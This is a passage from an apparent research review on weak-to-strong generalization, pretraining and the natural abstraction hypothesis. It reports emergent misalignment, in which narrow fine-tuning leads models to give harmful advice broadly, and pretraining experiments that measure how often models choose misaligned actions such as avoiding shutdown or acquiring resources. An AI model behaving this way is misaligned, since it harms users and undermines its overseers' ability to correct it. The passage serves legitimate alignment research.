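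*Measuring Inductive Biases* covers only prompting, and only two models that are now old. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) uses a similar design with fine-tuning, and separates a model's ability to extract a feature from its tendency to use it. The model it studies, RoBERTa, needed a great deal of pretraining before it tended to use grammatical rules rather than surface ones.

### Narrow training that brings out a broad concept

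A model can also generalize beyond its training examples to a concept nobody intended. Suppose developers fine-tune a chatbot on examples of harmful medical advice. "Give harmful advice about medicine" and "give harmful advice" both fit every example. More examples of the same kind would also fit both rules, so the model's initial bias decides which one it learns, however large the dataset is. If the broad rule is easier for the model to learn, the chatbot may start to give harmful advice about money or relationships too.

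Researchers call this kind of result emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to misaligned behaviour on a much wider range of prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from the better-known finding that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The paper credits Turner and colleagues and Soligo and colleagues with showing in 2025 that the effect occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. It occurs even when training adds only a single rank-1 adapter, which can shift one layer's output along just one direction. If such a small change is enough, the model had probably already encoded the broad concept in a form that training could easily use. This doesn't show that the broad rule is easier to learn than the narrow one. Testing that would require training a model on each and comparing them.

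Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for runs that fitted it equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. The search was limited, but it suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily reach a solution that fits the narrow data without broad misalignment.

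Zhang and colleagues also recorded the models' activations on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning. These activations could predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. This is close to a test of salience, but it predicts where the misalignment will appear, not whether the model will choose a broad rule over a narrow one. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations on the training and evaluation prompts in moderately to highly similar directions, as one would expect if both depended on a shared concept.

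These results support the view that a model's existing concepts shape how it generalizes, but they give no reason to expect the most salient concept to be the intended one. A student will improve on its supervisor if "correct" is more salient to it than "what the supervisor would say", but the same tendency makes it generalize badly if "harmful" is more salient than "harmful in this one area". This can happen even when every label is what the developers intended, because the narrow examples can fit both concepts.

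The strength of this evidence is disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment with narrow fine-tuning, but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples at first appeared to remove the misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. Some of what looks like a broad concept may therefore be a response to surface features of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tries to rule out another explanation, a general loss of ability, by pairing each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one and measuring capability and coherence along with eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.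 It describes why narrow data generalizes so broadly as an open question.

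## How does pretraining change what weak labels can bring out?

A model's tendency to learn some concepts rather than others comes largely from pretraining, so the same weak labels should affect a model differently if it has had more pretraining or was pretrained on different text. To study the effect of the amount of pretraining, Yao and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start close to the truth and trained students from hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining.

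### Starting close to the truth

In the theorem, each input is a list of *d* numbers, and the true answer is a fixed function, such as z³ − 3z, of a weighted sum z of those numbers. The weights define a direction in *d*-dimensional space. The supervisor uses the same function with a different direction, and training has to find a direction for the student. The correlation between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

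Both models are a single direction with the same curve, so the student could represent its supervisor exactly. It counts as the stronger model only because pretraining gives it a better start. Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which unlabelled data varies most. The inputs vary equally in every direction except one, where the variance is larger by λ. PCA finds roughly this direction. That helps the student if the direction is close to the true one. PCA doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so the weak labels are needed to choose between the two.

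Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the true one, so the angle between them is more than 89 degrees. The theorem is about "hard" concepts, whose curve has no overall linear or quadratic trend. For these concepts, the training signal is extremely faint this far from the true direction. Yao and colleagues adapt a 2025 result in which Jones-McCormick and colleagues showed that if the number of labels is proportional to *d*, a student with a random start makes no progress as *d* grows, even with correct labels. The student therefore does worse than any supervisor that is better than chance.

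The outcome is different if the student starts within a certain region around the truth. There, the average training step satisfies:

pull towards the truth ≥ μ × distance² − φ × distance

Here μ measures how steeply the loss rises around the truth, and φ bounds how much the supervisor's mistakes can shift the average step. The first term is larger when the student's distance from the truth exceeds φ/μ. At shorter distances, the supervisor's bias can cancel the pull toward the truth, and the student may stop improving.

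After training on *T* weak labels, the student's expected squared distance from the truth is at most:

q × (2 − 2τ) + (1 − q) × (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where q = (1 − δμ/d)^T

There is also a small term that vanishes as *d* grows. At the edge of the region, the correlation with the truth is τ, so the squared distance is 2 − 2τ. δ sets the step size, and *G* measures how noisy individual steps are. Since *q* starts at 1 and shrinks with every label, the bound falls from 2 − 2τ toward a floor. If τ is 0.9 and the floor is 0.08, the bound starts at 0.2 and falls to 0.14 when *q* is one half. Smaller steps lower the part of the floor that comes from noise, but not the part that comes from the supervisor's bias.

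The bound guarantees that the student stays near the truth, but it can't show that the student ends up closer to the truth than a supervisor that was closer before fine-tuning. Suppose the supervisor's direction is inside the region, at a distance *D* from the truth. A student with that direction would match every weak label, so the pull would be zero, and the first inequality then implies that φ/μ is at least *D*. The floor is therefore at least 2D², twice the supervisor's squared distance. If the supervisor is outside the region, the student is already closer to the truth before fine-tuning.

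The main simulation has the same limitation, because the students that beat the supervisor were ahead of it from the start. The supervisor's correlation with the truth was 0.5. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 beat the supervisor, and one that started at 0.1 did not. Training on weak labels did bring the successful students closer to the truth at first, but after many more steps their errors slowly rose back towards the supervisor's level.

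A further simulation, which varied the step size, is more convincing. One student started with a larger error than its supervisor because the main direction in its pretraining data had a correlation of only 0.4 with the truth. With a suitable step size, it still ended with a smaller error than the supervisor.

This is possible because averaging two directions with different errors can give a better one. If the student's correlation with the truth is 0.4, the supervisor's is 0.5, and their errors are at right angles, the direction halfway between them has a correlation of about 0.58. A student that moves from its starting point towards its supervisor can therefore pass through directions that are better than both, then get worse again as it approaches the supervisor. This fits the finding of Goel and colleagues that students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own.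 Pretraining may help both by putting the student close to the truth and by giving it errors that are mostly unrelated to the supervisor's.

### How close is close enough?

Yao and colleagues calculated the region's width for three curves. They could guarantee 6.1 degrees around the truth for a smoothed version of ReLU, 2.7 degrees for a modified version of it, and 0.6 degrees for a curve based on the hyperbolic tangent. They say these worst-case figures are meant to show that the region doesn't shrink as *d* grows, whereas the angle between a random start and the truth gets closer to 90 degrees.

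PCA needs a lot of data to get within a few degrees of the true direction. The ReLU example assumes that the variance in the main direction is only 5% higher than in the others. According to the same theory, PCA would then need about 70,000 unlabelled inputs per dimension to get within 6.1 degrees, even if the main direction were exactly the true one. A stronger signal would reduce this number, but in the proof it also makes the guaranteed region narrower.

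The researchers report that the region is much wider in practice, at about 50 degrees. But the model settled at that angle because of how they set up the simulation's data. They had fixed the correlation between the main direction and the truth at 0.65, which corresponds to an angle of 49.5 degrees. With a strong enough signal, μ was larger than φ at this distance, but with the weakest signal, the supervisor's bias (0.49) was larger than the pull towards the truth (0.40). At this angle, the theorem also requires φ to be at most about 42% of μ, not just smaller than μ. The simulation shows that conditions can be favourable at 50 degrees, but it doesn't locate the edge of the region.

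### Students from hundreds of checkpoints

In their experiment with language models, Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, both open models, as students. The supervisors were the one-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was reward modelling, with one dataset for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. Each dataset had 4,000 examples with true labels, 4,000 with weak labels and 4,000 for testing. Students made one training pass over the weakly labelled examples, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

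The pattern was similar for both models and both datasets. Students from early checkpoints, such as Pythia's first 15, did poorly. As pretraining went on, accuracy rose above the supervisor's and then levelled off with a lot of fluctuation.

The early failures are not surprising, because the supervisor stayed the same throughout while the student's base model was at first almost untrained. At the earliest checkpoints, the "strong" model may have been the weaker of the two. If its ceiling was below the supervisor's accuracy, there was no gap to recover. The researchers also trained ceiling models, but their plots compare the students' accuracy with the supervisor's and not with the ceiling, so these results don't show whether later students recovered a larger share of the gap or just had a higher ceiling.

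To explain the improvement, the researchers also trained linear probes on true labels at each checkpoint and compared the probes' accuracy with the students'. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that each measure accounts for over the first 50 checkpoints. Evaluation loss is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Model and dataset | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
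|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy predicts success substantially better than evaluation loss does. This holds in three of the four cases, but for OLMo on helpfulness the two predict it about equally well.

Part of the correlation comes from the design of the experiment. The students were linear classifiers on top of frozen models, so they differed from the probes mainly in being trained on weak labels instead of true ones. If a checkpoint's activations don't separate good responses from bad ones, both the student and the probe will do badly. The correlation could still help in deciding which checkpoints to try, but it does little to explain why students ignore their supervisors' errors. Full fine-tuning would be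 a better test, because a fine-tuned student can also use information that a linear probe can't.

Because the models were frozen, the experiment is also a poor test of the theorem. Given enough steps, a linear classifier trained with an ordinary cross-entropy loss can't get stuck because of a bad starting point, so the students from early checkpoints must have failed mainly because of their activations. The experiment therefore supports the view that pretraining provides better representations, but not the more specific claim that it provides a better starting point for the weights.

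The levelling off is also hard to attribute to the supervisor's bias, as Yao and colleagues do, because the floor in the theorem applies to a single student that trains for longer and longer. Each point on these curves is a separate student, trained for the same time but starting from a different checkpoint. The probes, which had true labels, also improved early and then fluctuated, so something about the later checkpoints probably contributed to the plateau.

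Yao and colleagues call the change from failure to success a "phase transition", a term from physics for an abrupt change at a threshold. Their theory does contain one, because when *d* is very large, PCA finds nothing until λ exceeds a critical value. But they describe the language models' accuracy as improving progressively, and they don't test whether a curve with a sudden jump fits better than a smooth one. Beating the supervisor is a yes-or-no outcome, so it can switch suddenly even when accuracy rises steadily. If accuracy rose by one point per checkpoint from 52% and the supervisor's was 62%, success would begin at the twelfth checkpoint, although accuracy rose no faster there. The curves show that weak-to-strong generalization appears during pretraining, but not that accuracy changes abruptly.

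### Knowing the subspace but not the direction

Pretraining may help even if it leaves the student far from the right answer. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a student that starts with much less knowledge of the task. A reward model has to add up the contributions of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input. For each task, pretraining has identified a smaller space of directions (a subspace) that contains the right one, but the student has to learn which one it is from the weak labels.

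In their simulation, the inputs had 1,024 dimensions and each subspace had 128. A random direction within the right subspace typically has a correlation of about 0.09 with the target, compared with 0.03 for a random direction in the whole space. A correlation of 0.09 still corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, so this student starts far outside the region that Yao and colleagues consider.

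Awano and Suzuki's student makes up for the poor start in two ways. It generates its own training inputs, and because of its pretraining these lie almost entirely in the right subspace. Directions outside the subspace then add little noise. The algorithm also transforms the weak labels, replacing each label *y*, after limiting its size, with y × e^y. This matters because of how the correlation *z* between a neuron and the target grows during training:

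ordinary labels: growth per step proportional to z^(p−1)

transformed labels: growth per step proportional to z

The number *p* measures how hard the target curve is to learn, and here it is greater than 2. In the simulation *p* was 4, so at a correlation of 0.09 the transformed labels speed up growth by a factor of more than 100, ignoring constant factors. The proof only covers target curves that have the same value at *z* and −*z*.

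If *s* is the dimension of the subspace, the number of weak labels needed grows like s^(3/2), however many dimensions the inputs have. Ordinary training without knowledge of the subspace needs a number that grows like d^(p−1). With the values from the simulation, these formulas give about 1,400 labels and about a billion, though they describe growth rates rather than exact counts.

In this model, pretraining helps mainly by letting the student choose informative inputs, more than by giving it a better starting point. If the student starts in the right subspace but then trains on ordinary inputs and labels, the formula becomes d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2), or about 130 million, so the better start reduces the total only by a factor of eight. The simulation was consistent with this. After 10,000 steps on weak labels, the target neurons that had started with a reasonable correlation reached about 0.95,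 whereas with ordinary supervised training the same student hadn't converged after 20 million steps. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, by contrast, students trained on a fixed set of questions, so they couldn't choose their inputs.

The theorem also doesn't show the student correcting its supervisor. The supervisor is already close to the target direction, and the bound on the student's error is never smaller than the supervisor's own error. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses the supervisor because it learns the task while keeping its other abilities, which the supervisor never had. This is a sensible goal, but it isn't the same as a positive PGR on the target task.

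The student could lose those other abilities, because when two tasks depend on similar directions, ordinary training on one can pull the other task's neurons towards its direction. In the simulation, the two directions had a correlation of 0.3, and ordinary training on the first task raised the correlation between the second task's neurons and the first task's direction to about 0.8. With weak labels and self-generated inputs, the second task's neurons barely moved. But the analysis covers only the network's first layer. Awano and Suzuki note that training the last layer on weak labels would push the other tasks' weights towards zero, because the supervisor's labels contain no information about those tasks. So they have shown that the student's features survive, but not that its finished reward model can still use them.

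### Is pretraining necessary?

Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is "fundamentally necessary" for weak-to-strong generalization, a claim they limit to large language models. Pretraining is not necessary for every model. The random-feature students of Medvedev and colleagues start from zero and still beat their supervisors if training stops at the right time. Yao and colleagues discuss this and several similar results in an appendix, including students that benefit from a penalty on large weights or from benign overfitting.

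The results are compatible because they make different assumptions. The random-feature student has unlimited weak labels and benefits from a truth that is smoother than the supervisor's errors. The theorem about random starts assumes a hard concept and a number of labels that grows only in proportion to *d*. If *d* is 1,000 and *p* is 3, the lowest value for a hard concept, ordinary training from a random start needs on the order of a million labels, not a few thousand, when the inputs have no main direction. The theorem rules out learning a hard concept only for this training method, from a random start, with this few labels. More labels would remove the obstacle, but if they were weak labels, they could also give the student time to learn the supervisor's errors.

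Pretraining may also be needed to make the assumptions of other theories realistic. Yao and colleagues point out that the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues assumes that the student's frozen representation can express the truth. Lang and colleagues assume that the student gives paraphrases the same answer, and Dong and colleagues assume that only a few directions matter for the task. For language, pretraining is the obvious reason to expect these properties, though an untrained network could have them on some tasks.

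A large language model also needs pretraining to be a strong student at all. A seven-billion-parameter model with random weights would probably learn very little from 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses, even if every label were correct.

This doesn't explain why a strong student avoids copying some of its supervisor's mistakes. It can do so only if the truth is easier for it to learn than the errors, which could be due to its architecture, its pretraining or both. The best way to isolate the effect of pretraining would be to compare students with the same ceiling but different pretraining. If one of them copied fewer errors, its higher accuracy couldn't simply be due to greater ability.

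### Training on the text without the labels

Burns and colleagues came close to such a comparison with a method they call generative fine-tuning, which was meant to make a task more salient to the student before it trained on any weak labels. The idea came from earlier work in which language models trained on unlabeled online reviews developed a prominent representation of sentiment.

They tried this on reward modelling, where ordinary students recover only about a tenth of the gap. Each example in their ChatGPT data was a conversation with at least two possible responses, which people had ranked. The researchers first trained the student to predict the text of all these responses, good and bad, without using the rankings, and then trained it on the weak labels as usual.

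This extra training improved the accuracy of both the students and the models trained on true labels. The researchers therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra training before they calculated PGR. Even with this higher ceiling, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. This is some evidence that the extra text changed what the student learned from the weak labels. If the text had only made the model better at the task in general, we would expect the student and the ceiling to improve by similar amounts, and PGR would not have to rise this much.

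When the team also used true labels to choose the best point to stop training, PGR reached about 30 to 40%, similar to some of the results on language tasks. Generative fine-tuning itself needs no true labels.

The responses may still have contained information about the right answers, a form of pretraining leakage. Some came from people or from stronger models, so a student that learned to predict them also learned what good responses look like, even without the rankings. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting responses only from weaker models, which would remove this problem. A comparison with the same amount of unrelated text would show whether the topic of the text matters or any extra training on text would be enough.

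Awano and Suzuki interpret the method using their theory, in which training on text about the task would concentrate the student's own outputs in the right subspace. Their theorem links this concentration to a more accurate result. The same training may also pull neurons that serve other tasks towards this subspace, making the student more likely to lose its other abilities. Burns and colleagues measured performance only on the reward-modelling task, so their results don't show whether this happened.

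### Changing what the model reads

Pretraining on more text can change which rules a model prefers as well as which rules it can represent, as *Learning Which Features Matter* found with RoBERTa and grammar. Because probes test only what a model can represent, their accuracy may be a poor guide to when a student is ready for weak labels.

The content of the pretraining text matters as well as the amount. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how much AI appeared in this text and how it was portrayed. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents, and filled the gap with other text. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including fictional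 stories, news articles and research papers. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one version and behaving well in the other.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant two possible actions. One action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, was misaligned but useful for many goals. Some questions were based on articles and others on textbooks. The researchers had written the synthetic documents only for the article questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

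| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions with no matching documents. Documents about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not carry over. The questions are multiple-choice, so they measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from how the model itself would act in a long task. The reported uncertainty covers only differences between prompts. Each pretraining run took around 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, and a second run on the same data might have given somewhat different results.

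All four models then went through identical post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into a chatbot. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about aligned AI. So the same labels produced quite different models. Both post-training sets included safety examples, but these were mostly about misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, rather than deception or seeking power. More relevant examples might have narrowed the difference.

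The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI started out more misaligned than the one with ordinary pretraining, but was less misaligned after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on descriptions of bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier for post-training to target. If this is right, pretraining separately affects a model's initial inclination and how easily labels can change it. The concept-inference model of Somerstep and colleagues also treats the two separately. The explanation is tentative, and Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such documents left models more misaligned after post-training.

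Adding the documents about aligned AI only in the last 10% of base-model training kept most of the benefit. Generative fine-tuning also comes late, just before training on the weak labels, so a developer might be able to prepare a student for weak supervision without repeating its whole pretraining.

Neither experiment shows how pretraining text affects whether a student copies its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues used weak labels but measured only the share of the gap their students recovered, and Tice and colleagues used ordinary post-training data. A more direct test would be to train Tice and colleagues' four models on labels from one weak supervisor. The reversal in their results suggests that the base models' initial answers might not predict which student would do best.

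## Are the concepts people care about natural ones for a model?

A concept is salient to a particular model, so a result for one student may not hold for another. If a concept is natural, many different learners will arrive at it because of the structure of the data, and we could expect to find it even in models that nobody has trained yet. That would help most with models more capable than people, because most measures of salience need true labels, which nobody would have. But calling a concept natural is a much stronger claim than calling it salient, and much harder to test.

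### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known version of the claim comes from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he starts by observing that most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away from it. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, chaos soon wipes out information about where each ball started, and only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain predictable. Wentworth calls a short summary of the information that matters far away an abstraction.

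His hypothesis combines three claims: most physical systems have summaries like this, the summaries match the concepts people use every day, and many different kinds of learners will find them. The first two are empirical, and he expects the third to rest mainly on theorems.

An earlier post, *Alignment By Default* (2020), explains why learners might converge on the same concepts. A simulation of every molecule in a forest could predict the forest perfectly without containing anything simple that corresponds to "tree". Real networks can't handle that much information, so they do better with a summary that keeps only what is relevant elsewhere. As evidence, the post cites networks trained without labels in which a single neuron, or a single direction in the activations, responds to trees.

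### When two learners must share a concept

The later, formal version concerns latents. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but infers in order to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent L is natural if it meets two conditions:

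mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

redundancy: X₁ alone determines L, and so does X₂ alone

Suppose the observations are the exact states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Once Alice knows the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give her no further information about those in the other, so temperature satisfies mediation. She can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk alone, so it satisfies redundancy.

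Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is a function of any latent Bob might use, as long as Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. All the information that the two chunks share has to pass through Bob's latent, and temperature is part of that information. They also prove the converse, that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if each observation determines Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. This is because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since both trivially satisfy mediation.

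The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the two batches will have the same majority. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first (one bit would mean having no idea). The theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

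The majority is not itself a natural latent, because it doesn't satisfy mediation. If Carol knows only that heads came up more often, she will still expect about 900 heads in the second batch after seeing 900 in the first. The full list of flips in the first batch satisfies mediation, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. The bias comes closest to meeting both conditions, since the batches are independent once the bias is known, and Carol can estimate it from either batch to within about three percentage points.

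This result guarantees less than the hypothesis requires. If Bob stores the raw data from one chunk of gas, the temperature is a function of what he stores, so the theorem holds even though Bob has no concept of temperature. The function can also be very hard to compute. In an example a few sections ago, two activations together determined whether an answer was correct, yet no linear probe could read it off. Wentworth and Lorell argue that learners with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents explicitly, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

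The result also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into observations and on their predictions about them. A model that is much better than people at predicting something won't share their predictions about it. And many pairs of observations have no natural latent.

### From a natural concept to a few labels

Wentworth expects a few labels to be enough, partly because of how children learn words. A child can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so the child must already have narrowed down what it could mean. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he adds that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another. Examples that only roughly indicate one of them would then be enough to identify it.

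For a student trained on weak labels, this argument has at least five steps, and each needs its own support:

1. The intended concept is natural.
2. This particular student has learned it. People who live near the equator may have no concept of snow, however natural snow is.
3. The student encodes the concept in a form that training can easily use. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, linear probes on the base model were less accurate than fine-tuning, so this holds only partly.
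4. Few other concepts that the student has learned fit the labels about as well.
5. There are enough labels to pick out the concept, but not enough to teach the student its supervisor's errors.

*Alignment By Default* describes the last step as a window, with enough labels to identify the intended concept but too few to favor copying the supervisor, and warns that this window may not exist. A rough calculation shows how wide it could be. If a supervisor is right 80% of the time and its errors are random, each label carries at most about 0.28 bits of information about which concept is intended. Picking one concept out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so it needs at least about 36 labels, and picking one out of a million needs only about twice as many. In the earlier Bayesian illustration, where the truth had a head start of 500 nats, copying a supervisor of this accuracy became more probable than the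 truth after about 1,000 labels, so the window would run from roughly 36 labels to 1,000. With a head start of 20 nats, that would happen after about 40 labels, leaving almost no window.

Naturalness supports the first step and makes the next two more likely. It helps much less with the last two, because the supervisor's rule could also be natural. Wentworth's estimates in *Alignment By Default* reflect this. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal counterpart of human values. If they did, he gave only a 10–20% chance that training on human data would make a system use it. These are one person's guesses from 2020, but they show that the hypothesis's main proponent doubted the labels more than the concept.

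### Do different networks converge?

Different networks seem to organize their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they improve, according to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

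Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. It is 1 if the lists are always identical and, with the 1,024 pairs in the test, about 0.01 if they overlap only by chance.

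Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models' representations converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and networks prefer simple solutions. The paper also mentions that models may converge because researchers build similar systems on similar hardware and often try to make them resemble people.

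Several papers from 2026 have re-examined these results. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores expected by chance for networks of that size, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. The models still placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances.

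Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be just another vehicle. In a collection of millions, a vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million picture-caption pairs and kept the number of neighbours at ten, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection doesn't make agreement impossible. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable.

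Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the upward trend. On tests of reasoning and knowledge they don't, and the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones' scores worse than a simple average would have. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend holds for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. Short captions may therefore explain some of the levelling off, though Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words. Both papers find that models of different kinds still agree much less than models of the same kind.

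A model's representations depend on its training method as well as its size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text encoder with 109 million parameters whose representations match those of vision models better than those of language models 660 times larger do. If the structure of the world mainly determined a model's representations, we would not expect the training method to make such a big difference.

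The comparison between language models is the most relevant to weak-to-strong generalization. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of pictures from the same category, such as a single breed of dog, and compared how the models ranked the similarities among the captions. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that a concept salient to one language model will often be salient to another. It is weaker evidence that such concepts are natural, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

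None of these scores measures whether models share a particular concept. Two models could agree on most neighbours even if only one encodes whether an answer is correct, because correctness may account for only a small part of the variation between inputs.

### A model that divides the world differently

Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge considers the case where the hypothesis fails. The system that guards the diamond might predict the camera feed with a model of the world that has no part corresponding to "diamond". A direct translator would then have to start from, say, a description of individual atoms and work out what people would call a diamond. That could be harder to learn than predicting what a person watching the video would believe. This is the ontology problem, where an ontology is the set of things a model of the world treats as existing.

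The hypothesis gives a reason to expect that the worst case won't happen, because a system with limited capacity would need something like the concept of a diamond. *Alignment By Default* makes this prediction only for the foreseeable future, since the argument depends on systems being unable to track every molecule. The argument therefore gets weaker as systems become more capable, and the most capable systems will be the hardest to supervise.

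Wentworth sketches a more specific answer in *What Does The Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK* (2022). If the diamond has a tiny flaw, the flaw shows up in many frames of the video, so it is part of the summary that links those frames. If a thief blocks the camera with a screen showing a diamond without that flaw, the later frames depend on a different summary. In principle, we could then see from the system's own model that it treats the two diamonds as separate objects.

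According to the post, an efficient system might never compute what is happening behind the screen, because it doesn't need this to predict the video. One might still be able to find out by running the system's model of physics forward. The mathematics also gives a single summary that mixes the diamond with the wall and the lighting, and in 2022 Wentworth didn't know how to separate them. This test would also fail completely against a perfect picture of the diamond.

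Language models learn from text that people wrote, and predicting that text well requires human concepts, whether or not those concepts are natural in the physical world. A commenter on the 2021 post makes the same point about pictures with English captions. This argument makes the ontology problem less pressing for today's language models, but it is less reassuring about a system that learns mostly from other kinds of data, or one that discovers concepts people don't have yet. The same commenter compares this last case to a culture without the number zero.

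### Trees and justice

The usual example for the hypothesis is trees, but people mostly want to align AI systems with less tangible concepts. Another commenter on the post doubts that "justice" is as natural a concept as "tree". A concept is natural if it depends mainly on the thing it describes. Ideas about justice may partly reflect the general logic of cooperation, which many learners could discover, but they also depend on human instincts and on accidents of evolution and culture.

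The commenter adds an argument from compression. A learner's goals don't affect what information it should keep about a system if it can keep everything relevant, but they do if it has to discard some. Learners with different goals may therefore share the broad outlines of a concept but disagree on the details.

People living in the same environment can also use different concepts. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia kept track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some thought the island was a refuge for emergencies. Both the Micronesian and Western methods of navigation work, which suggests that a concept can be useful without being the only one that learners would find.

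Wentworth accepts that people with different needs will use different abstractions, but he argues that they choose from the same discrete set, so there is no ambiguity about which one a person is using. His claims about human values vary in strength. *Alignment By Default* treats human values as one component of the natural concept "human", much as branching patterns are a component of "tree". The 2021 post claims only that the things people care about, such as other people, are natural. This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it isn't enough for a student that has to learn how people weigh those things against each other.

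### What people say is natural too

The most serious objection for weak labels applies even if the whole hypothesis is true. A model that predicts text well needs a concept of what people say about a subject, and perhaps separate concepts of what different groups say. When the labels come from people, these concepts fit the labels better than the truth does. Wentworth agrees in the comments that a concept can become natural just because enough influential agents use it, since it then helps to predict events in many places.

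The two conditions for a natural latent show how this could happen. Suppose the observations are documents by people who share a misconception. The belief can be inferred from any one document, and it explains why the documents agree. The truth meets neither condition, so for a model that learns only from these documents, the misconception is the natural concept. Real training data also contains corrections, measurements and the consequences of being wrong, so it often includes evidence of the truth, though the strength of that evidence varies by subject.

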